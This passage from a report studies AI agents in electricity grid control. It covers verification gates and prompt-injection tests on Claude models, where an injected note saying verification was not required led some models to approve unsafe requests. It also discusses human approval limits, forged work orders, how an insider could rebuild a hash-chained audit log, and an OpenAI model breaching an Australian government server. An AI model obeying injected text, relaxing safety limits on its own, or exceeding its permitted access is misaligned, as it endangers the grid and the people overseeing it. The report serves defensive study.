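The gate can also fail without an attacker. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The anchored check reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced it to 12%.

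Smart meters help less when the error is in the utility's records, because those records also list which phase each meter is on. The same mistake can therefore affect both the network model and the interpretation of the meter readings. A separate communications channel makes a meter an independent check on telemetry, but not on the records that describe the meter. Without an attacker, solar telemetry is truthful, and an anchored check that reread it did almost as well as one that used smart meters.

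A trial step can reveal a wrong label because the voltage rises somewhere the model did not predict. But the gate has to keep the step small in case the model is wrong. In most of the failures, the gate used only a quarter of the requested change, and the typical discrepancy was less than twice the random variation in the measurements. A larger step would be easier to interpret but more likely to cause the violation the trial is meant to prevent.

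The gate worked better against some other record errors. It cut unsafe approvals by more than half, to 10%, when a line's recorded impedance was wrong, and to 3% when the records wrongly listed an installation's voltage control as on.

### Claude models as grid agents

Xia also tested whether a language model would make the same mistake as the conventional gate. On 4 November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled requests on the simulated feeder. They had tools to run the state estimate, predict the effect of a request, read up to 12 smart meters and make one trial step. Each tool result had a label showing the source of its data. The models could approve a request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a person.

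Xia expected the models to trust the false estimate. A simple script that trusted it approved all 29 unsafe requests under attack. But the models read at least one smart meter in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to, and under attack they often cited the meters' higher readings when they reduced or refused a request. Under two versions of the attack, none of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests caused a violation.

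Xia puts the upper bound on their failure rate at 2.1%. This is optimistic because the 174 decisions came from only 29 requests, which three models each handled under both versions of the attack. With 29 independent trials and no failures, the bound would be about 12%.

A simple prompt injection also disrupted some of the checking. In one set of episodes, the request included a note from the aggregator saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the installations making the request and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. The note's wording never changed, so a persistent attacker who adapted it might do better.

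Putting the checking rules in the prompt did not clearly help overall. It prevented the full approvals under attack. With wrong phase labels, however, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. These differences could be chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations, so the rules, which were simpler than the gate's statistical tests, were part of the problem.

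Applying the independent-evidence gate to the models' original decisions removed seven of their eight violations and added none. But the models were already cautious, granting only 68% to 76% of the power installations asked to export when the data was clean and the request safe. The trusting script combined with the gate granted 96%, and under attack it let through one unsafe request in 29. For a decision this narrow, a utility might do better with a simple program and a good gate than with a language model.

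In another experiment the next day, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the model submitted. In the mandatory version, it accepted an approval only if it came with a token that the checker had issued for exactly those export limits.

| Model | Episodes with voluntary use of the checker | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory |
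|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce violations, because the models already used it almost every time. The small increases under the mandatory version could easily be due to chance. All but one of the violations occurred after the checker gave a wrong approval, mostly because of wrong phase labels. In the remaining case, a trial step by the checker briefly pushed the voltage over the limit.

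A mandatory check still protects against an agent that skips it. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the mandatory one, where the grid refused all its approvals. The experiment included the same kind of injected note, but a more persuasive one might have stopped the models from using the checker, which would have made the requirement matter much more.

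### Limits of the study

All these results come from steady-state simulations of one feeder, and the requests near the limit all arose in the same part of it. The language model tests used one developer's models, a few cases and tools that Xia designed. The labels on the tool results may have encouraged the models to check their sources, but many utilities' software has no such labels.

The gate's main assumption is that an attacker who controls the solar telemetry cannot also alter the smart meter readings. This may be true if separate companies run the two systems, but a utility that collects both sets of data through the same network or stores them in the same database would have to check whether it holds. The study covers only voltage on a distribution feeder. Smart meters do not measure the flow on a transmission line, so a gate for line switching would need another independent source,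 such as separately connected meters at the substations.

Although the anchored calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond, getting a smart-meter reading on demand takes minutes. A solar installation can usually wait that long for permission to export more power, but an operator trying to relieve an overloaded line may not be able to.

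## Human approval and levels of autonomy

When a software check cannot determine whether to allow a command, it usually passes the decision to a person. The tests of the Greek governance layer, TwinGridShield and NRT-Bench had no human approvers, and most experiments with real people have used office tasks. Those experiments suggest that an approval step stops some harmful actions but lets many through.

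### What an approval establishes

An approval can be formally valid even if the approver exercised no judgement. The Greek system's approval token shows that a particular operator released a particular call, but not that the operator knew what the call would do. An approver can make an informed judgement only if they see the relevant facts, understand them and have time to check them.

Suppose an agent asks to open L-214 after the storm, as the tampered work order instructs. A prompt that says only "Open L-214?" leaves out everything that makes the command dangerous. The approver would need at least:

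- the operator's original request, in the operator's own words
- the exact device and action, as the software recorded them and not as the agent describes them
- the predicted result, which is up to 720 megawatts on a line rated for 500
- the document that called for the step, and who could have edited it
- the age and source of the measurements behind the prediction

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar screen for office agents. The screen repeats the user's instructions, names the exact action, states its combined effect with earlier steps, and links each claim to evidence. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all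 look right because the problem is in the earlier copying step.

Good information is little help to someone who cannot follow what the agent is doing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a supervisor needs a working understanding of the system's state and likely next actions, the authority to intervene, and enough time to do so before harm occurs. An operator who has spent an hour only watching may need several minutes to work out which power lines are in service.

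### How people respond to agents' requests

Hossain and colleagues tested their screen on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions in settings such as email and procurement. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
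| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full event log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People using each of the two fuller screens let through 7 of 30 such violations. This is a concern for switching, where the danger often comes from the order of the steps. The statements about consequences were also correct by design, but the software that would have to produce them detected 89% of violations in a separate test.

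Half of the requests in the study were bad, whereas harmful commands in a control room would be rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and operators behave like the volunteers who had the best screen. For every 1,000 commands, they would refuse about 142 safe ones, and they would stop the harmful one about three times in four. No control room could work with that many refusals, so operators would probably start to approve commands more readily, including harmful ones.

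Weaknesses in user approval already contribute to problems with agents that work on people's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on a mode that approves everything, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

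A high approval rate is poor evidence that an agent's proposals are good. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject proposals and why, but a low rejection rate could still mean either a reliable agent or an inattentive operator. To tell the difference, a utility could insert proposals it knows to be unsafe into simulator sessions and count how many its operators catch.

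### Automation bias among trained operators

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead an operator to open the wrong line because the agent recommended it (an error of commission) or to overlook an overload because the agent raised no alarm (an error of omission). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that language models make errors of commission more likely, because people put less effort into finding another interpretation when a recommendation is fluent.

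The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. Refusing a request on an approval screen usually takes extra effort too, since it means finding another solution, while approving takes one click.

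Trained operators may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested such experts, and they found much weaker effects than the studies that used paid online participants, who had little reason to check carefully.

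But even experts can accept an autonomous system's wrong decisions. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested people supervising drones that explained their decisions. Online participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status when the drones were right but only 23% when they were wrong. Five domain experts also accepted a wrong decision, believing the drones had found a person who was not there.

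There is very little direct evidence from grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a test of a neural network that recommends responses to possible outages. The test measured completion time, remaining violations, trust and heart-rate variability, a sign of mental workload. The method would suit a study of agents well, but the paper reports results from only one pilot participant.

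### Where an agent's loop closes

If people cannot examine every proposal, a utility has to decide which ones need a person. *A-CPES* offers a scheme for this. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's work into seven segments, which together form one loop:

1. Accept a goal in ordinary language and relate it to procedures and market rules.
2. Gather the context.
3. Decide which optimisation problem to solve, and what to do if it has no solution.
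4. Run the solvers, simulators and forecasts.
5. Turn the solution into a switching sequence, carry it out and correct errors.
6. Negotiate with other parties and delegate work to them.
7. Store what it has learned for later sessions.

The loop closes at the point where the agent's output takes effect with no person in between. The framework has five such positions:

| Position | Where the output takes effect | What the person does | Typical use |
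|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nowhere outside the agent | Reads the results | Any time scale |
| Advisory | In the dispatch organisation, as advice | Decides on every output | Day-ahead plans, outage schedules |
| Approval | In the models and plans used for dispatch | Checks selected stages, over minutes to hours | Dispatch revised during the day |
| Envelope | On physical equipment | Sets limits and steps in if the agent leaves them | Voltage control, battery schedules |
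| Negotiation | In commitments to other parties | Audits afterwards | Combining many small power sources |

Zhang and colleagues keep the agent out of protection and the fastest frequency control, where engineers need predictable behaviour that they can test in advance. Elsewhere, the agent's level of autonomy depends on how much information the decision combines, how hard an error is to reverse and how long a person has to react. By those criteria, the agent would have less autonomy to open a transmission line than to charge a battery.

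### Autonomy levels and the evidence for promotion

The position says where the agent's output takes effect, and a separate scale from A0 to A5 says how much the agent may do. Each promotion requires its own evidence:

| Level | What the utility authorises | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No agent | None |
| A1, read-only | Which information the agent may retrieve | Complete source labels, and decisions that staff can replay |
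| A2, advisory | Also, which kinds of problem it may pose | An explanation for why staff accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also, which constraints it may propose to relax, without executing the result | Relaxation choices that reflect physical importance in rare conditions |
| A4, bounded loop | Also, limits on the whole course of an operation and on commitments to others | Compliance at every step, and no conflicting commitments |
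| A5, supervised | All of the above | Records of successful takeover drills in rare conditions |

Evidence of an agent's reliability must come from rare conditions because its performance over thousands of quiet hours does little to predict how it would handle an emergency. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet. If an agent handled 30 independent rare events without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, using the usual 95% confidence bound. Most of the events would have to come from a simulator, so the simulator's errors would also affect the evidence.

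The utility must also revalidate the level whenever the agent's tools or memory change. But an agent that stores experience changes its memory after nearly every session. Taken literally, the rule would cancel each promotion almost as soon as the utility granted it. A utility could avoid this by freezing the memory between reviews, but the agent would then lose some of the learning that is essential under the framework.

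### Authorising a goal instead of each action

At the higher levels, the operator no longer approves individual commands. Zhang and colleagues would have the utility authorise a goal together with four limits. For an agent that has to relieve L-214 during the evening peak, they might be:

- A problem family: the agent may change generation and battery output in the northern region, but may not switch lines.
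- A set of permitted relaxations: it may use up to 20 megawatts of load reductions that customers have agreed to in contracts.
- A trajectory envelope: every intermediate state must stay within line ratings and satisfy the N-1 rule.
- A commitment quota: it may reserve at most 30 megawatts of batteries owned by others.

The trajectory envelope would catch the substation sequence that opens line A before closing line C. The quota would limit how often agents promise the same battery twice, if all agents use the same register.

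Such limits work only if people are willing to decide in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

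After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that reviewed each action separately. Members of the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the rules group were approved automatically by an "allow" rule.

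The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. Some unwanted actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The study still suggests a risk for utilities. Engineers who cannot agree on a relaxation in advance may write "ask the operator" into the authorisation, and operators would then still have to approve individual actions.

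### When the dispatch problem has no solution

The case for goal-level authorisation starts from dispatchers' workload. Renewable generation makes operators revise schedules more often and makes unsolvable problems more common, while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot grow as fast as this work. Zhang and colleagues add that a dispatcher who must read and understand every output within a fifteen-minute cycle cannot keep up with the agent. If this is true, people have to authorise limits and leave individual actions to the agent.

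Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, are more cautious and conclude that agents should not set safety boundaries or make grid-operating decisions on their own. They work at China Southern Power Grid's research institute and write about research agents, but their premises also apply to dispatch. Equipment limits stay fixed even when a problem is hard to solve, and choosing which assumption to change is an engineering judgement. In their view, more autonomy is justified only when experts can review the evidence and control what the tools do.

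A hypothetical example shows where the two views differ. An area needs 560 megawatts at 6 p.m. Local generators can supply 100, and the only line into the area is rated for 400, so the area is 60 megawatts short and the optimisation problem has no solution. The agent raises the line's limit to 460 in its own version of the problem and runs the solver again. The new schedule meets every limit in the revised problem, but on the real grid the line would carry 15% more than its rating.

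Approving each action might not catch this. The dispatcher would see a request to run the local generators at 100 megawatts, which is within their range, and a schedule marked as feasible. The agent made the harmful decision earlier, when it changed the limit, much as the agent in the auditor example had already copied the invoice rows. Zhang and colleagues note that the changed problem then becomes the baseline for later checks, but this is true only if those checks take their limits from the agent. A physical gate with its own copy of the ratings would compare 460 with 400 and block the schedule.

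Blocking it leaves the 60-megawatt shortage in place. A dispatcher might know that the line can carry 440 megawatts for half an hour in an emergency and that a factory has agreed to reduce its load by 20 megawatts, which together would cover the shortage. The dispatcher might also find that the forecast of 560 megawatts is wrong. Meng and colleagues want an explanation before anyone changes the problem, since missing data or a wrong unit can also make a problem look unsolvable.

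Goal-level authorisation could handle the case well if the list of permitted relaxations included the emergency rating, with its time limit, and the factory's contract. The agent could use those, and would have to return the problem to a human if they were not enough. But a looser rule, such as "may exceed line ratings by up to 15%", would let the agent put 460 megawatts on the line even on a hot, still day when it could not safely carry 400. How well the authorisation works depends on whether engineers anticipate such conditions.

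The workload argument against human approval is weakest for relaxations. At the 33 seconds that Hossain's volunteers needed, a dispatcher could make at most 27 approvals in fifteen minutes, and real switching decisions would take longer. Approving every setpoint is unrealistic on a busy grid, but a relaxation is one decision that may affect dozens of setpoints. A utility could let software check ordinary schedules against fixed limits and refer each relaxation to a person. Zhang and colleagues expect unsolvable problems to become routine, which could make these referrals pile up too, but they give no figures for how often such problems would occur.

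The two positions are compatible up to level A3, where the agent may propose a relaxation but not carry it out, but they conflict from A4 onwards. For now, the cautious position is better supported at those higher levels, because neither paper measures how well agents choose relaxations, and the agents in the Oak Ridge study could not complete an N-1 test.

### Whether the loop must be delegated whole

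Duke Energy's study agents already cast doubt on the claim by Zhang and colleagues that an agent must handle the whole process to be useful. Zhang and colleagues argue for it by considering what happens when each segment is missing. Without the first, a person has to translate the goal into a formal problem. Without the second, the agent has no information about outages or weather beyond what the existing models contain. Without the seventh, it starts every cycle with no experience from the last.

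These points show that a partial agent does less, but not that it saves no work. A second counterexample is GridOptions, which Viebahn and colleagues (2025) describe as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a control room. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* criticises it for offering only one-way recommendations, yet the transmission operator TenneT deployed it. That makes it hard to believe that partial help is worthless, although deployment does not prove a benefit and GridOptions is an advisory tool, not an agent that runs the whole loop.

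The framework's own levels also depend on partial use. An agent at A1 only reads and one at A2 only advises, and a utility would have to run them long enough to collect evidence for promoting them. Zhang and colleagues reply that all seven segments operate in every position and that a person is only a gate on the loop. But if a dispatcher who carries out the agent's advice counts as part of a complete loop, the claim no longer rules out advisory systems, and it gives a utility no reason to delegate execution.

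### Taking back control

A utility that suspects someone has manipulated its agent must be able to withdraw it at once, possibly during an emergency. Staff must then do work they may not have done for months. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes the underlying problem as an automation conundrum, in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the automation becomes more reliable.

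Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how well 204 students took over when automation failed in simulated air traffic control. For half of the students, the software highlighted conflicts (aircraft on converging paths) and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself. The software missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning in both groups. Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster. Fatigue and high workload made students resolve fewer of the missed conflicts.

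The students were not professional controllers, and a system that fails a fifth of the time keeps people more alert than a more reliable one would. Still, the result points in the same direction as an earlier meta-analysis summarised by Griffiths and colleagues. It found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become worse at recovering when the automation fails.

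In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that investigators named a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. Guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly fly by hand.

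*A-CPES* proposes an equivalent for grids. At levels A4 and A5, the utility must periodically withdraw the agent and test whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. In fifteen-minute dispatch, they would have to produce a safe schedule within fifteen minutes. The drill is necessary because staff can lose this skill while all the agent's performance figures remain good.

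Withdrawing the agent with advance notice tests whether staff can do the work, but not whether they would notice the agent's mistakes. The students in the air traffic study had to do both. A utility could therefore also run simulator sessions in which the agent keeps working but makes a planted error. Some drills should interrupt a switching sequence halfway, because staff who do not know whether the agent has already opened line A could make matters worse by starting again.

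If the work has outgrown the available dispatchers, as the argument for delegation assumes, they will fail a full-workload drill however skilled they are. The utility would then need a simpler fallback that people could run by hand, such as a conservative schedule with larger margins and fewer changes. This schedule would cost more, and the utility would have to prepare it before giving the agent control and keep enough generation and staff available to use it.

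## Audit records and responsibility

After a utility takes back control from an agent, it has to find out what went wrong. Suppose L-214 opened after the storm and the line beside it, L-215, overloaded and tripped. A forged work order, a deceptive tool, a wrong line number or a false reading could each have made the breaker move in the same way. Investigators can tell these causes apart only from the audit trail, the stored record of what the agent read and proposed and what happened next.

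### What the record has to contain

For the altered work order, a complete record would hold the following:

| Item | In the work-order case | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Flows, ratings and breaker positions, with their times | Whether the agent and the gate had a correct picture of the grid |
| Retrieved text and its source | The order as the ticketing tool returned it, and the account that last edited it | Whether someone planted the false step |
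| Model version | The model, its settings, its standing instructions and the tool descriptions | Whether the agent's behaviour changed after an update |
| Proposed call | `open_line` with L-214 | Whether the agent named the wrong line |
| Gate decision | The predicted 720 megawatts on L-215, and whether the gate released the command | Whether the gate failed or never ran |
| Approval | Who approved the call, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the approver had the facts |
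| Execution | The command that SCADA sent and the breaker's response | Whether the equipment received the approved command |
| Measured result | Flows and voltages afterwards | Whether the prediction was right |

The audit record needs its own copy of the work order, exactly as the agent read it, because the attacker may restore the original text before investigators open the ticketing system. Without that copy, investigators could not tell whether someone planted a step or the agent made it up.

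TwinGridShield keeps a much shorter log. According to Rafy, each entry holds a digest (a short fingerprint) of the grid's state, the command, the decision and the reason for it. Such an entry could show that the gate released the command to open L-214, but not why the agent proposed it. Investigators would also need a separate copy of the grid's state to repeat the calculation, because they cannot recover the state from its digest.

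Meng and colleagues, writing about research agents, recommend keeping records of failed runs and rejected assumptions as well as successful results. They also recommend linking these records so that a reviewer can tell whether an error came from a misread source, a modelling mistake, a failed calculation or a lapse in oversight. The equivalent in a control room would be to keep every blocked proposal, since three refused attempts to open L-214 before a successful one would suggest a campaign.

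### The recorder that substations already have

Grid engineers reconstruct faults with a sequence-of-events recorder. It notes each time a breaker, relay or alarm changes state, typically to the millisecond, using synchronised clocks. After a blackout, engineers merge the lists from many substations to find out which line tripped first. An invented extract might look like this:

```text
18:02:11.304  L-214 breaker  open command received
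18:02:11.361  L-214 breaker  open
18:02:58.940  L-215 relay    overload trip
```

Engineers can usually explain a relay's action from such a list because they know its settings, and with those settings it should always respond to the same current in the same way. An agent's action also depends on what it read, what it remembered, which tools it had and which other agents it used. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of the recorder. They propose storing the input snapshot, the retrieved passages, the model version and the random seed for every decision, but nobody has tested this on a working grid.

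The two records are most useful together. If the agent's log uses the same clock as the recorder, investigators can match each released command to a breaker movement. A movement with no matching command means that someone else operated the breaker or that the agent's log is incomplete.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, so investigators who have it can repeat the draws.

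Even then, the model may produce a different output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The chips that run language models may change the order depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is selected, and every later token depends on that selection.

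The vendor of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn the version involved in an incident. To replay the incident, investigators must also give the agent the stored tool results, because the live tools would return current power flows and perhaps a corrected work order.

Replay is therefore more useful as an experiment than as a reconstruction. Investigators could run the agent 100 times with the false step in the work order and 100 times without it. If the agent opened L-214 in 60 of the runs with the false step and in none of the others, the false step almost certainly caused the difference. If it never opened the line in either set, investigators would learn less, because an agent that opens the line about 3% of the time could still produce no openings in 100 runs.

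The gate is a fixed program, so rerunning it with the same settings and stored inputs should produce the same decision. An investigator can therefore usually establish exactly why the gate released a command, but can only estimate why the agent proposed it. This is another reason to leave the final decision to the gate.

### A hash chain in three records

An audit trail is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. TwinGridShield guards against this with a hash function, which turns any text into a digest of fixed length. The same text always gives the same digest, while changing one character gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, each digest also covers the digest before it:

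```text
h_t = H(h_(t−1) | r_t)
```

Here H is the hash function, r_t is the new record, h_(t−1) is the previous digest and the bar means that the software joins the two. The example below uses invented digests, shortened to four characters:

| Record | Content | Original digest | Digest after someone alters record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes to open L-214 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Gate blocks the command | a94d | e215 |
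| 3 | SCADA opens L-214 | 3f60 | 5b08 |

The original records show that the line opened although the gate had blocked the command, so someone must have bypassed the gate. To hide the bypass, an employee changes "blocks" to "releases" in record 2. An auditor who recalculates that record's digest then gets e215 instead of the stored a94d. If the employee also replaces a94d with e215, the digest stored for record 3 no longer matches, because it depends on a94d.

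The employee could also recalculate record 3 and store 5b08, which would make the whole chain consistent again. The auditor would notice only by comparing 5b08 with a copy of 3f60 that the employee could not reach. Rafy calls such a copy a trusted checkpoint. A utility could create one by sending the latest digest to an outside organisation every minute. Anyone who controlled the log could still rewrite records added since the last checkpoint.

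Rafy's software verified an intact chain of 4,000 records and, in a separate test, detected a change to an earlier decision. Both results show that the program works, but neither test involved an attacker who rebuilt the chain.

### What an intact chain leaves open

The chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false, so the first entry is no more trustworthy than the system that supplied it. If falsified solar telemetry leads a gate to approve an unsafe request, the log will preserve the false voltage.

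An auditor also cannot tell from the chain whether it is complete. An event that the software never logged leaves no gap, and deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid unless a checkpoint covers them. A sequence-of-events recorder would reveal a breaker operation missing from the chain, but it would not show that an agent had sent the network model to an outsider, because that moves no equipment.

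A utility can reduce omissions by having the gate write each record before it releases the command, and refuse the command if it can't write the record. A full disk could then block an urgent command, so operators would need a separate way to switch by hand, with its own log.

An intact chain is also no evidence that a decision was right, because the digests would match even if the gate had used outdated line ratings.

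### Source labels and the agent's explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose giving everything an agent reads a provenance label, which records its source and security zone, and grading free text separately from measurements. Security zones are parts of a utility's network that it keeps apart, such as the control system and the office network. The software would refuse to use material from one zone in another without permission. This limits the agent's usefulness, since much of its value comes from combining information from different zones.

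A label for the false step might look like this:

```json
{"text": "Open L-214 before resetting the relay",
 "source": "work order WO-5817, version 3",
 "edited_by": "contractor account 22",
 "zone": "office network",
 "kind": "free text"}
```

Investigators could compare version 3 with version 2 and find the added step within minutes. However, the label identifies only the account, not the person using it, so the contractor would appear to have written the step that an intruder added.

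Ordinary software has to attach the labels, because an attacker could get a model to write false ones. The software also has to keep the labels when the agent summarises a document. If the agent saves a note from the work order that L-214 must be open before a reset, the note should carry the work order's label. When a note draws on several documents, the software usually cannot tell which one supplied which part, so the cautious rule is to attach all their labels. Zhang and colleagues predict that an agent's memory will otherwise turn into operating practice that nobody approved and that never sets off an alarm.

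The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence than any of these records. In the earlier example, the agent's stated reason for opening L-214, "Required before relay reset", repeated the attacker's claim. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that led to the call. Mylonas and colleagues used stored records rather than the model's reports to check their four rules. The explanation is still useful because it would lead investigators to the work order.

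### Who answers for the open line

Meng and colleagues hold that responsibility for a research agent's work stays with researchers and institutions. The same is true of a control-room agent, which cannot pay damages or lose a licence. But several institutions had a part in opening L-214, besides the intruder and the contractor whose account the intruder used:

| Organisation | What it controlled | Finding that would count against it |
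|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's resistance to injected text, and its updates | It weakened that resistance in an update without telling customers |
| Tool supplier | The ticketing tool and what it returned | Its tool removed the edit history before the agent read the order |
| Integrator | The connections between the model, the tools and the equipment | It gave one agent both contractors' text and `open_line`, with no physical gate |
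| Grid operator | Permissions, line ratings, staffing and the decision to use the agent | It kept outdated ratings or gave approvers no time to check |

Courts would divide liability according to contracts and national law. The engineering question is who could have prevented the harm. Rafy argues that a safety assessment must cover the language model and also the information sources, the software that passes on tool calls, the network model, the permissions and the operator.

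The case against the integrator and the grid operator is the strongest, because the original example had no physical gate even though public warnings about prompt injection had made the failure foreseeable. The developer has a reasonable defence, since opening a line is ordinary work and the order looked like a procedure. That defence would be much weaker if the developer had sold the model for control rooms on the basis of a test against fixed attacks.

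Small changes to the facts would change who is responsible. If a gate existed but used ratings that were too high, scrutiny shifts to whoever maintained the ratings. If the agent wrote L-241 when the operator had asked for L-214, and no document contained the error, the ticketing supplier and the contractor are no longer responsible. If a shift operator approved the command on a screen that said only "Open L-214?", the people who designed the screen deserve more of the blame than the operator.

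It seems fairer to hold each organisation responsible for what only it can change than to hold the grid operator mainly responsible. Some responsibility does belong with the operator, because only it knows the state of the grid and can refuse to connect an agent. But a small operator, such as a waterworks, cannot inspect a language model or negotiate with its developer, and a developer that bears none of the losses has less reason to improve.

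That division works only if investigators can get the records. The developer knows when it changed the model, the tool supplier has the edit history and the utility has the grid data, so each may hold the main evidence against itself. A utility would need contracts that require its suppliers to keep these records and hand them over after an incident.

### The Medicare portal breach

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026, though not a grid incident, shows how slowly an agent's unauthorised actions can come to light. The website, Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent belonged to OpenAI, not to the agency, and there is no sign that anyone had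 manipulated it.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting interface. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

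Documents tabled in parliament give most of the dates below, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. in eastern Australia (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
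| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

Detection took up to 54 days, although OpenAI had records of the agent's activity all along. Its staff found the breach only because the July attack on the company Hugging Face had prompted them to search old runs. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases.

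Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored training in real time, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this had let the company report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. This is only one case, but the difference between 48 hours and 83 days suggests that logs are much more useful when software checks them continuously.

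OpenAI took at least another 29 days to disclose the breach after documenting it. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he conceded that it should have shared partial information sooner. After the email, nine more days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach. A utility could avoid part of that delay by giving its suppliers a 24-hour contact.

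The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved, as IT-Online reports. An early notice is still worth sending, but the recipient should preserve its own logs and expect corrections.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, the Australian government said it would make it mandatory. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This protection could affect detection as well as disclosure,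 because companies have less reason to search their logs if they expect to be fined for what they find.

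## Government guidance on agents and operational technology

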